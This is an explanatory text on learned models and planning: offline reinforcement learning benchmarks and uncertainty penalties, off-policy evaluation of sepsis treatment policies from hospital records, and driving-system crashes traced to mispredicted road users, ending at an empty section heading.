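Although the method is designed for human judgements, the answers came from a program that compared each prediction with the true next state. People would make mistakes and might miss subtle errors. Each question also covered only one step, so the tests don't show whether people could judge predictions that span several steps.

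Preferences contain much less information than recordings. A model trained from scratch needed about a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded steps, so the method is better suited to repairing an existing model than to learning physics from nothing. Choosing questions by disagreement didn't always help. On two tasks with continuous states, RENEW had higher errors than evenly spread questions when each question compared two predictions, but lower errors when each compared eight.

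Because RENEW looks for disagreement among its networks, it would also ask relatively few questions about errors they all share, such as the low leg swing. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement but did not test whether a planner earned more reward with the repaired models.

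## Planning from a fixed dataset without new trials

Agents such as PETS correct their models by trying out the plans they choose. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until training is over, so it can't correct its model this way. If a walking robot's model wrongly predicts that a low leg swing is safe, the robot can practise that swing in the model for days without a fall, then trip as soon as it walks for real.

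Researchers plan without new trials because fields such as medicine and driving have large records, and mistakes in them can cause harm. An agent could stay close to the recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4's penalty encouraged, but this limits how much it can improve. It could instead use *pessimism*, which lowers a plan's score where the model's prediction is uncertain. A plan may then differ from the recordings as long as the model seems able to predict its outcome.

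### The D4RL datasets

Much of this research uses *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that pairs each fixed dataset with a simulator. The agent learns only from the dataset, and researchers then test the finished policy in the simulator. Fu and colleagues chose simulated tasks because they considered off-policy evaluation too unreliable and because real-world tests are hard to standardise.

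The most common tasks involve the half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Each robot has four datasets:

- *Random* contains a million steps from an untrained policy.
- *Medium* contains a million steps from a policy whose training stopped early.
- *Medium-replay*, also called *mixed*, contains the 100,000 to 200,000 steps that an agent recorded while training up to the medium level.
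- *Medium-expert* contains two million steps, half from an expert and half from a weaker policy.

D4RL also includes mazes, where an agent may have to join parts of different recordings to find a route, and simulated-hand tasks with only 25 human demonstrations each. A score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. The benchmark is still available. *Minari* (2026) describes a public library of 338 datasets, including 31 from D4RL.

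### Two ways to penalise uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, trained a policy on MBPO's short rollouts but changed the reward:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × u(s, a)

Here *u* estimates the model's error for that state and action, and the weight λ sets how much the error counts.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a cut-off, labelling each state-action pair as known or unknown. An unknown pair sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

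Suppose plan A has ten steps with a predicted reward of 1 each, and plan B has ten steps with 0.8 each. Plan A's total uncertainty is 4, all at the sixth step, while plan B's is 0.5, spread evenly across its steps. The table omits discounting and sets κ to 1.

| Scoring rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 10 | 8 | A |
| MOPO, weight 1 | 6 | 7.5 | B |
| MOReL, unknown above 2 | 2 | 8 | B |
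| MOReL, unknown above 5 | 10 | 8 | A |

MOPO switches from plan A to plan B once the penalty weight exceeds about 0.57. With a threshold of 2, MOReL gives plan A six rewards of 1 and then four of −1. Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO's graded penalty allows a plan to take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which MOReL's cut-off rules out.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in an absorbing state, but that state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative one.

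### What the guarantees assume

MOPO's guarantee requires *u* to be at least as large as the model's true error for every state and action, including those missing from the recordings. If λ is also large enough for the penalty λ*u* to cover the return lost to that error, a policy's real return is never below its penalised return.

In the example, plan A's real return would then lie between 6 and 14, and plan B's between 7.5 and 8.5. Choosing B guarantees a return of at least 7.5. It may mean giving up a much better plan, but the loss can't exceed 8, which is twice plan A's penalty. Recorded behaviour should have a small penalty because the model was trained on it, so the learned policy should do about as well as the recorded one or better.

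The weight given by the theory is often very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the next-state probabilities lowers the reward by almost 1 at every step. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose the weight.

MOReL's guarantee requires the model to be accurate, within a stated error, for every state-action pair labelled "known". The possible loss from this error grows with the square of the effective horizon, as in the simulation lemma. A further loss arises if the best policy reaches a pair not labelled "known", and its size depends on when that first happens. With the same rewards and discount, this loss is at most about 73 if it happens after 100 steps, and 1.3 if it happens after 500. More data of the same type won't remove this loss if the recordings never cover what the best policy does. Kidambi and colleagues proved that, in the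 worst case, no offline method can do much better.

In practice, both methods estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. MOPO takes the largest standard deviation that any network predicts, and MOReL takes the largest distance between the predictions of any two networks. Neither estimate meets the theory's condition, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that MOPO's has no theoretical guarantee. If all the networks confidently predict that the low leg swing will succeed, neither method penalises it. MOPO's estimate also includes randomness in the world, so it can penalise an action even when the model predicts the probabilities of its outcomes perfectly.

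### The results in 2020

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on the 12 hopper, walker and half-cheetah datasets. Its scores averaged about 37, compared with 24 for MBPO without the penalty. It did best on the mixed datasets and poorly on some medium ones. On the walker's medium dataset it scored 18, while a model-free method that stayed close to the recorded behaviour scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that a single half-trained policy tries too few different actions for the model to learn what other actions would do.

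MOReL averaged 64 on the same tasks. It beat MOPO on every hopper and walker dataset but lost on every half-cheetah dataset. The two methods also trained their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether a cut-off is better than a graded penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues compared predicted and real returns throughout training on other recordings of four robots. The return in MOReL's pessimistic model never rose far above the real one. Without the HALT state, the policy improved at first, but on three of the robots its real performance fell after a few hundred updates, which suggests that it was exploiting the model.

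A pessimistic agent could still outperform the best run in its recordings. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it also had to jump. The best recorded run had a return of 1,809 under the new reward, while MOPO reached 4,017, MBPO 2,971 and the best model-free method 1,070. When a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, MOPO's return was slightly higher than that of the best recording, but MBPO's was close to zero.

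### When a perfect model makes things worse

If model errors were the only problem, these methods should improve as their models do. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the simulator and changing nothing else. Without model error, every uncertainty penalty is zero, so all the penalty methods reduce to the same procedure. The table compares this procedure with MOBILE, the leading penalty method at the time, and with RAVL, the remedy they proposed.

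| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Same method, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |

The short rollouts cause the problem. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one metre per step, the recordings cover the first 5 m, and each rollout has three steps. A rollout can reach 8 m only on its last step. The agent uses the value at 8 m to update the value at 7 m, but it never updates the value at 8 m because it never takes an action from there.

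If the true value at 8 m is 0 but the untrained network outputs 50, then with γ = 0.9 the value at 7 m moves towards 45 and the value at 6 m towards 40.5. The policy learns to walk down the corridor towards a reward that doesn't exist. Because one network produces all the values, raising the value at 7 m can also raise the value at 8 m, and the estimates can keep growing.

Sims and colleagues call 8 m an *edge-of-reach* state, meaning that some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but none can reach it sooner. In their benchmark runs, the values exploded although the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no larger than the real ones. Exploitation of predicted rewards therefore can't explain the explosion. They also built a small two-dimensional task in which the same failure occurred even with a perfect model. Correcting the values of only the edge-of-reach states, which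 made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed it completely.

RAVL trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for each next state. The value functions disagree most at edge-of-reach states, where none of them is trained, so using the lowest estimate reduces values most where they are least reliable. The method is still pessimistic, but about values rather than transitions.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the recorded data, where the models are uncertain, so a penalty for model error also lowers the values of those states. This conclusion applies to benchmarks whose learned models are already accurate. Where the physics is harder to learn, an agent may need to be pessimistic about both model error and the values of edge-of-reach states. If the model were known to be perfect, running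 full-length rollouts would also avoid the problem.

### Planning for the average instead of the worst case

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) describe a method that relies on longer rollouts and uses no uncertainty penalties. They argue that pessimism can make an agent ignore good actions because the recordings lack them. Many models fit the same recordings. A fully pessimistic agent plans for the worst of these models, while a Bayesian agent plans for their average, weighted by how plausible each one is.

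Suppose two models in the earlier example are equally plausible. Plan A returns 6 under one and 14 under the other, while plan B returns 7.5 and 8.5. The pessimist compares the worst returns, 6 and 7.5, and picks B. The Bayesian compares the averages, 10 and 8, and picks A.

A Bayesian agent can also adapt after deployment. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines and a dataset that covers only the first, which pays 1 half the time. An agent with a strong enough penalty plays the first machine for all 100 rounds, whatever the second one pays. The Bayesian agent tries the second machine and then settles on whichever seems better. If it makes ten trial plays and then chooses correctly, it earns on average 3 less than the penalized agent when the second machine pays 1 20% of the time, and 30 more when it pays 1 80% of the time.

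NEUBAY trains 100 networks and uses one of them throughout each rollout. The policy has a memory, so it can learn to recognise from experience which network best matches its surroundings. A rollout continues until the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. On most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longest quarter of rollouts had a minimum length of between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task.

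Long rollouts make the agent rely less on the estimated value of the final state, which may be too high. With γ = 0.99, overestimating that value by 100 raises the starting state's estimated value by 95 after a five-step rollout, but by only 8 after 256 steps. When rollouts were cut off at a lower level of disagreement, one that 10% of the recorded steps exceed, NEUBAY's average score on the 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

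NEUBAY avoids explicit conservatism, such as a penalty, but still limits how far the agent can rely on the model by stopping rollouts where disagreement is high. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also avoids pessimism and argues that uncertainty penalties keep agents from making full use of a model's ability to generalise.

### Where each approach does better

The usual argument for pessimism is that an offline agent can't check its guesses. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that optimism about unfamiliar actions helps an online agent collect useful data but leads an offline agent to confidently pick poorly supported actions. It concedes that pessimism may miss regions of high value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise presents penalizing poorly covered actions as a principled response to limited data.

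This argument is stronger against optimism than against Bayesian averaging, which counts bad outcomes as well as good ones. But averaging works only if the plausible models include the true one or something close to it, so it can't remove an error that all 100 networks share. The slot-machine agent also explores after deployment. That is reasonable when a bad play loses half a point, but a robot that tests an unfamiliar leg swing might break.

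Across 33 datasets, neither approach was better overall. On the D4RL locomotion datasets, NEUBAY scored 80.1, close to the 83.6 scored by VIPO, the best penalty method. MOPO scored 70.3 in this comparison, which used a newer version of the datasets than the 2020 tests. In D4RL's ant mazes, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best pessimistic model-based method averaged 64.9.

Ni and colleagues also grouped the datasets by quality and coverage. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage. On medium-quality data with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15.

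Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY itself barely changed its locomotion average, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4. But the effect varied between datasets. On the hopper's medium dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the ant mazes, even the smallest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0 on the four tasks where NEUBAY had any success. A penalty therefore doesn't always help when data are narrow. Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY for low-quality or moderately varied data when the agent can adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring penalties where safety matters most.

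### Choosing the settings without trials

These scores depend on the chosen settings. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by running the resulting policies in the true environment, and reported the best results. They describe this as common practice, including for the methods they compared against. Because the policies learned offline but were selected using online trials, the scores show what each method can achieve with good settings rather than what a user who can't run trials should expect.

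Recordings alone may not be enough to choose MOPO's penalty weight. If MOPO picks plan A with a weight of 0.5 and plan B with a weight of 1, and nobody has ever tried plan A, no recording can show which weight is right. Choosing the weight that gives the highest penalised score doesn't work either, because a smaller penalty can only raise that score.

Fu and colleagues warned in 2020 that online tuning leads to overly optimistic expectations. They set aside some D4RL tasks for tuning and others for the final test, so that each method is tested with settings chosen on other tasks. This is closer to real use, but it requires similar tasks where trials are possible, and the best settings may differ from task to task, as NEUBAY's did. Ni and colleagues suggest testing candidate policies on the range of models that fit the recordings, although errors shared by those models would affect the test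 too.

Off-policy evaluation could compare the candidates using recorded outcomes instead of a model's predictions. Fu and colleagues doubted this method partly because of a 2017 contest on placing online advertisements. The contest's dataset was exceptionally large, but the estimates still varied so much that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.

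## Sepsis treatment policies judged from hospital records

To evaluate a new treatment policy, researchers take the records of patients whose doctors made their own treatment decisions and estimate how those patients would have done under the policy. They can't try an unproven policy on patients as freely as they can run a policy learned from D4RL in a simulator.

Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. The AI Clinician, a program published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, learned a dosing policy from intensive-care records. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered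 the program's critics and called it a proof of concept "nowhere near ready" for use on patients.

### How the AI Clinician learned a policy

The developers took 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at a Boston hospital. They used 80% of them for learning and the rest for choosing among the learned policies. They cut up to 72 hours of each record into four-hour steps and then built a model in five stages:

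1. Each step had 48 entries, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted steps with similar entries into 750 groups, which served as the states. Two further states stood for death and discharge.
2. Fluids and vasopressors each had five dose levels, one for no drug and four that each held a quarter of the recorded doses. Together they made 25 possible actions.
3. A patient who survived earned a reward of +100 at the end of the record, and one who died earned −100. The discount factor was 0.99.
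4. For every state and action, the program counted which states came next. If 40 patients in state 517 received action 8, and ten of them were in state 203 four hours later, the estimated probability of that transition was 0.25.
5. Starting from a random policy, the program worked out the value of every state, switched each state to the action with the highest value, and repeated this until nothing changed.

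The resulting policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. The developers then applied it to a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. Doctors there gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have done so 30% of the time.

Each modelling choice left something out.

| Choice | AI Clinician | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Sepsis patients whose treatment continued | Decisions to withdraw treatment |
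| State | 750 groups | Differences within a group, and recent trends |
| Time step | Four hours | The order of events within a step |
| Actions | 25 dose combinations | Antibiotics, ventilation and exact doses |
| Reward | Survival | Lasting harm to survivors |
| Transitions | Counts, without those seen fewer than five times | Rare reactions to treatment |

When hospital records are divided into four-hour steps, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor within a single step. The record of that step may show normal pressure together with the drug. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) warned that a program could learn from such steps to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that four-hour steps are coarse. They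 described them as an initial trade-off between the availability of data and the ability to model sudden changes, and wrote that later versions might use shorter steps.

Grouping patients differently can also change the policy a great deal. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained similar policies on 19,275 patients from the same Boston database. They sorted the records into 100 groups and repeated this four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and with 200 groups agreement fell to 14%. In another experiment, the only treatment the program could choose was a breathing tube, and it recommended one far more often than doctors did. It had learned to identify patients who needed more care but had no other treatment to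 recommend. The overuse disappeared when the team added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

Komorowski and colleagues checked the AI Clinician's transition table by generating 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. The predicted death rate was 22.47%, and the real one was 22.5%. This is a weak test of the new policy, because a table of transition counts will almost automatically reproduce the average outcome of the treatment it was built from, even if its predictions for other treatments are wrong.

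### Weighting recorded histories

The developers didn't rely on the table to score the new policy either, because such estimates are often biased. They used *importance weighting*, a form of off-policy evaluation that uses the recorded outcomes. A history counts for more if the new policy would have been likely to give the doses that the doctors actually gave. Its weight is a product over all its steps:

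weight = product of P(recorded dose under the new policy) / P(recorded dose under the doctors' policy)

Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose half the time at each of ten steps, and the new policy always gives it. Each matching step multiplies a patient history's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single different dose makes the weight zero. About one history in 1,024 matches at all ten steps, and it has a weight of 1,024.

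In a database of 10,240 such histories, about ten will match. If ten do and eight of those patients survive, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,240 = 80%. If 13 match and 11 survive, the same calculation gives an impossible 110%. *Weighted importance sampling* prevents such results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories, which here gives 11/13, or 85%. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as data accumulate.

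The AI Clinician study used the weighted version. It also assumed that the policy would give the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 doses, so that no history had a weight of exactly zero. This assumption makes little practical difference. If doctors gave two doses equally often and the policy recommends one of them, a history with one mismatch counts about 2,400 times less than a full match.

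The team trained 500 versions of the policy, each with a different grouping of patients, and chose the one with the highest lower confidence limit on the held-out Boston records. In the second database, this policy had an estimated return of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The second database was not used to choose the policy, so this estimate avoids the optimizer's curse, which would have inflated the policy's score on the Boston records.

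The estimated benefit is very large. A return of 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8% or lower, while 16.4% of patients in the second database died in hospital. Imperial College London was more cautious about the size of the benefit in its announcement, an article by Wighton headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*.

### How few patients count

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted histories that would give an estimate of about the same precision. A common formula is

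effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If ten histories have equal weights, the effective sample size is 10. If one has a weight of 1,000 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, it is about 1.02, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler measure, the number of patients with a weight above zero. Their test data contained 3,855 patients, but on average only 25 had received exactly what the learned policy recommended. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients. Long histories rarely match because each step is another chance for the doctor to choose a different dose. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

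*Doubly robust estimation* tries to get more out of the data by combining a model with the weights. It begins with the model's prediction and then uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single treatment decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

predicted outcome of the recommended dose + weight × (actual outcome − predicted outcome of the dose given)

Suppose the model predicts that 80% of patients will survive on the recommended dose. Doctors gave that dose to 50 of 100 patients, and 35 survived, five fewer than predicted. Each of the 50 has a weight of 2, so the correction is 2 × (−5) / 100 = −0.1, and the estimate falls to 70%. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it gives the right answer if either the model or the weights are right.

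In sepsis records, so few patient histories match the learned policy's treatment choices that correcting the model's estimate with weights can be unreliable. Using the model alone, Gottesman and colleagues estimated their learned policy's return at about 70. In their set-up, a return of 50 meant that nobody died, and 70 would also have required stays less than half as long. A weighted doubly robust estimate favoured the learned policy over the doctors' treatment, but the model's overestimates partly inflated it. An estimate using weights alone was too noisy to show a clear advantage.

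### When sicker patients get different treatment

All these estimates assume that the record contains every *confounder*, which is a factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the patient's outcome. If the record omits one, the estimate can be wrong no matter how many patients the record covers.

Suppose a drug improves survival for everyone, and doctors give it mostly to patients who look very ill. The record doesn't include how ill each patient looked. The table shows 1,000 patients of each type.

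| | Less ill | More ill | Together, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Survived with the drug | 95% | 60% | 64% |
| Survived without it | 90% | 50% | 83% |

An evaluator who sees only the last column will estimate that 83% of patients would survive if nobody received the drug and 64% if everyone did. The true figures are 70% and 77.5%, so the evaluator would wrongly choose to withhold the drug. A million more records of the same kind would only make the evaluator more certain of the wrong answer. Doubly robust estimation doesn't help, because neither the model nor the weights can account for how ill each patient looked. If the records included this, the evaluator could compare treated and untreated patients who looked equally ill.

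Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that a record includes every confounder, so researchers have to ask doctors what they considered. The team's algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on what happens to such patients without treatment, and it rated that option above the treatments with known poor results.

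In a simulator, researchers can check a policy's estimated performance by running the policy. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag hid simulated sepsis patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the learning program. Both weighted importance sampling and a learned model gave optimistic estimates for the new policy, but the policy performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

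### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of giving no fluids or vasopressors to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions in the original study. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the weights for this policy keep only patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest ones. They argued that the AI Clinician's score doesn't have this problem, because its policy prescribes more vasopressor than doctors do. That makes the policy different from doing nothing, but it doesn't show that the patients who matched it were typical, and in Gottesman's test of a similar policy the matching patients were not.

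Jeter's team also trained its own version, using one-hour steps and 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. In one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, while the policy recommended no treatment. Jeter's team blamed the reward, which depends only on survival. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on a fraction of their patients, and that one selected case proves little. They also defended the reward, citing earlier trials which found that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can lower long-term survival. The case is weak evidence about the AI Clinician itself, but Komorowski's team had no outcomes under its policy that could refute the concern.

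The original study's other main evidence was that patients died least often when their actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found similar curves for their own learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment, all with the fewest deaths where the given and recommended doses matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph. A low death rate among matching patients therefore doesn't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their graph was also flawed because it averaged the dose differences over a patient's stay, so someone who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

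Three of the AI Clinician's developers also co-wrote Gottesman's 2018 paper, and both groups recommend staying close to what doctors already do. This limits the policy much as pessimism does in other offline methods. The AI Clinician could choose only fairly common actions, and in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. The model therefore has some data about each action, but there can still be few complete patient histories that match the policy and can be used to evaluate it. For example, if doctors choose the recommended action 5% of the time at each step, only one patient in 400 matches for two steps in a row.

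### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision. The patients had septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, and were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Every hour, the policy decided whether to add a second one, vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood chemical that often rises in shock. The design addressed two of the complaints about the AI Clinician, its long time step and its lack of short-term rewards.

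The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug slightly earlier, at a median of four hours after the onset of shock instead of five, and at about half the norepinephrine dose.

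Weighted importance sampling put the policy's return 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 52. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, hours in which doctors acted as the policy recommended were associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital than hours in which they didn't (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). However, among patients for whom the policy recommended starting vasopressin and doctors did start it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour.

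The team calculated that, to explain this association, an unrecorded confounder would have to make both agreement with the policy and death about 1.46 times as likely. The records lacked the source of the infection and how soon doctors controlled that source, either of which could be a confounder. A factor of 1.46 is modest compared with the invented drug example, in which sicker patients were eight times as likely to receive the drug and several times as likely to die.

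Two further checks used comparisons in which the policy should have had no effect, such as whether a patient died in an odd or an even hour. Neither showed a significant association, which is some evidence against serious confounding. But the link with lower mortality was sensitive to modelling choices. When the team reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association also lost statistical significance with two-hour steps or with equal weights for all parts of the reward.

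Rimawi (2025), in *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, argues that how sick patients are when they start vasopressin affects survival more than the exact timing does. A patient who starts at a low norepinephrine dose may do well because the shock was milder. Statistical adjustment can remove the part of this difference in severity that the hospital record captures. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

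### Tests on patients

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have checked the predicted benefit of either policy against the outcomes of patients treated under it. The studies compared predictions with the records of patients treated without the policy. Kalimouttou and colleagues write that bedside use would first require randomised trials. Choosing at random which patients are treated under the policy makes them similar, on average, to the other patients in the trial, including in ways that are not recorded.

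The AI Clinician has reached hospitals in a limited form. Imperial College London's *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes an observational study in four British intensive care units. The program runs on live patient data so that researchers can test its technical reliability and record the doses doctors choose. An April 2026 copy of the registry entry still listed the study as enrolling. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* describes a second study, in which the program runs on bedside computers. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, senior doctors evaluate the program, and the study has only 64 participants, including the doctors. That is too few to detect a realistic difference in deaths. Neither study appears to have published results.

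Randomised trials have tested some of the treatments that these policies favour, but not the policies themselves. *The PRECISIO Pipeline* (2026) reports that trials in sepsis found no difference in outcomes between giving more and less fluid. According to *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review of the 2025 study, earlier trials of vasopressin also found no significant reduction in deaths. A policy could still help by picking the right patients for a treatment that doesn't help when everyone gets it, but showing this would require a trial of the policy.

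New policies still appear without such trials. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, learned a steroid-dosing policy from one hospital database and tested it on another. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found that most studies in the field develop models instead of testing them on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends treating most of these programs' outputs as hypotheses, because the records show what doctors chose, not what would have happened under another treatment.

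## Collisions after driving systems mispredicted other road users

Unlike the sepsis policies, driving systems carry out their plans, and within seconds the other road users' actions show whether the software predicted them correctly. After some crashes in the United States, the company or federal investigators have published what the software had predicted.

### From tracked road users to a planned path

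Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes the software of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. *Perception* finds the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists around the robotaxi, classifies them, and tracks their positions and speeds. *Prediction* draws the scene as an overhead image with about 60 layers, one of which might mark pedestrians holding a phone. A neural network uses this image to predict several possible paths for each road user and the probability of each. The *planner* then chooses the robotaxi's own path.

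Zoox's software predicts where other road users will go over about the next eight seconds, and it recalculates these predictions every tenth of a second. *Improving multi-task agent behavior prediction*, from the driving-system developer Motional, gives the same two figures. Zoox's engineers don't have to label the training data by hand, because the recordings show where everyone went next.

A simplified example shows how a planner can use the probabilities. A car is edging out of a driveway ahead, and the robotaxi can either brake firmly or steer to pass behind the car. The table gives an invented return for each outcome.

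| Plan | The car pulls out | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brake firmly | −3 | −3 |
| Steer behind the car | −1 | −100 |

If the predicted chance that the car pulls out is 90%, steering has an expected return of −10.9, so the planner brakes. At 99%, steering has an expected return of −1.99, so the planner steers. The choice changes at about 98%, so slightly overestimating the chance that the car pulls out can be enough to cause a crash.

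The other driver may also react to the robotaxi. In Zoox's earlier design, the planner received one set of predictions, which did not depend on the path it then chose. Amazon Science reports that Zoox has been working on separate predictions for each path the robotaxi might take. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one component that predicts what other road users will do, generates the car's own paths and produces signals for checking them.

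Developers often measure these predictions by the average distance between predicted and actual positions. Kapania (2025), in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?*, reports that improving this average didn't always improve Motional's driving, another case of objective mismatch. A false prediction that a car will cut in, for example, can make the system brake unnecessarily. Motional therefore also tests how early its software anticipates particular events, such as a real cut-in or a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

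### The bus whose front section disappeared

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible connection. Cruise explained the crash in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

A Cruise car's sensors detected both sections of an articulated bus as it pulled out of a stop. When the bus entered the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and the bus soon slowed down. The car's software predicted that the hidden front section would keep moving forward and that the rear section would follow it. The car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph, but nobody was hurt, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

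The software modelled the bus as connected sections, with the rear following the predicted path of the front. The back of a bus does follow the front, and it is usually sensible to keep predicting the motion of something hidden, since a pedestrian who walks behind a van is still there. But because the sections are connected, the front must also be slowing down if the rear is. The software gave its prediction for the hidden front section priority over what the sensors detected of the rear.

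Cruise had introduced this behaviour in a software release on 12 January. The company updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the collision and said the problem would not recur.

### The pickup that two cars hit

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the central turn lane. The pickup's front wheels, now at the back, pointed to one side, so it travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck, with part of it sticking out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) records that both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

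Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a persistent mismatch between the direction the towed pickup pointed and the direction it moved, but neither document gives the predicted path or the rule behind it. The software may have predicted that the pickup would move along the length of its body, as a vehicle on its own wheels normally does. At 10 metres per second and an angle of 20°, the predicted position after one second would be 3.4 m to one side of the real one, almost a full lane away. The software may instead have predicted that the pickup would swing back into line behind the tow truck.

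Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. It owned all of them and had already installed a fix between 20 December and 12 January, so no one had to return a car.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

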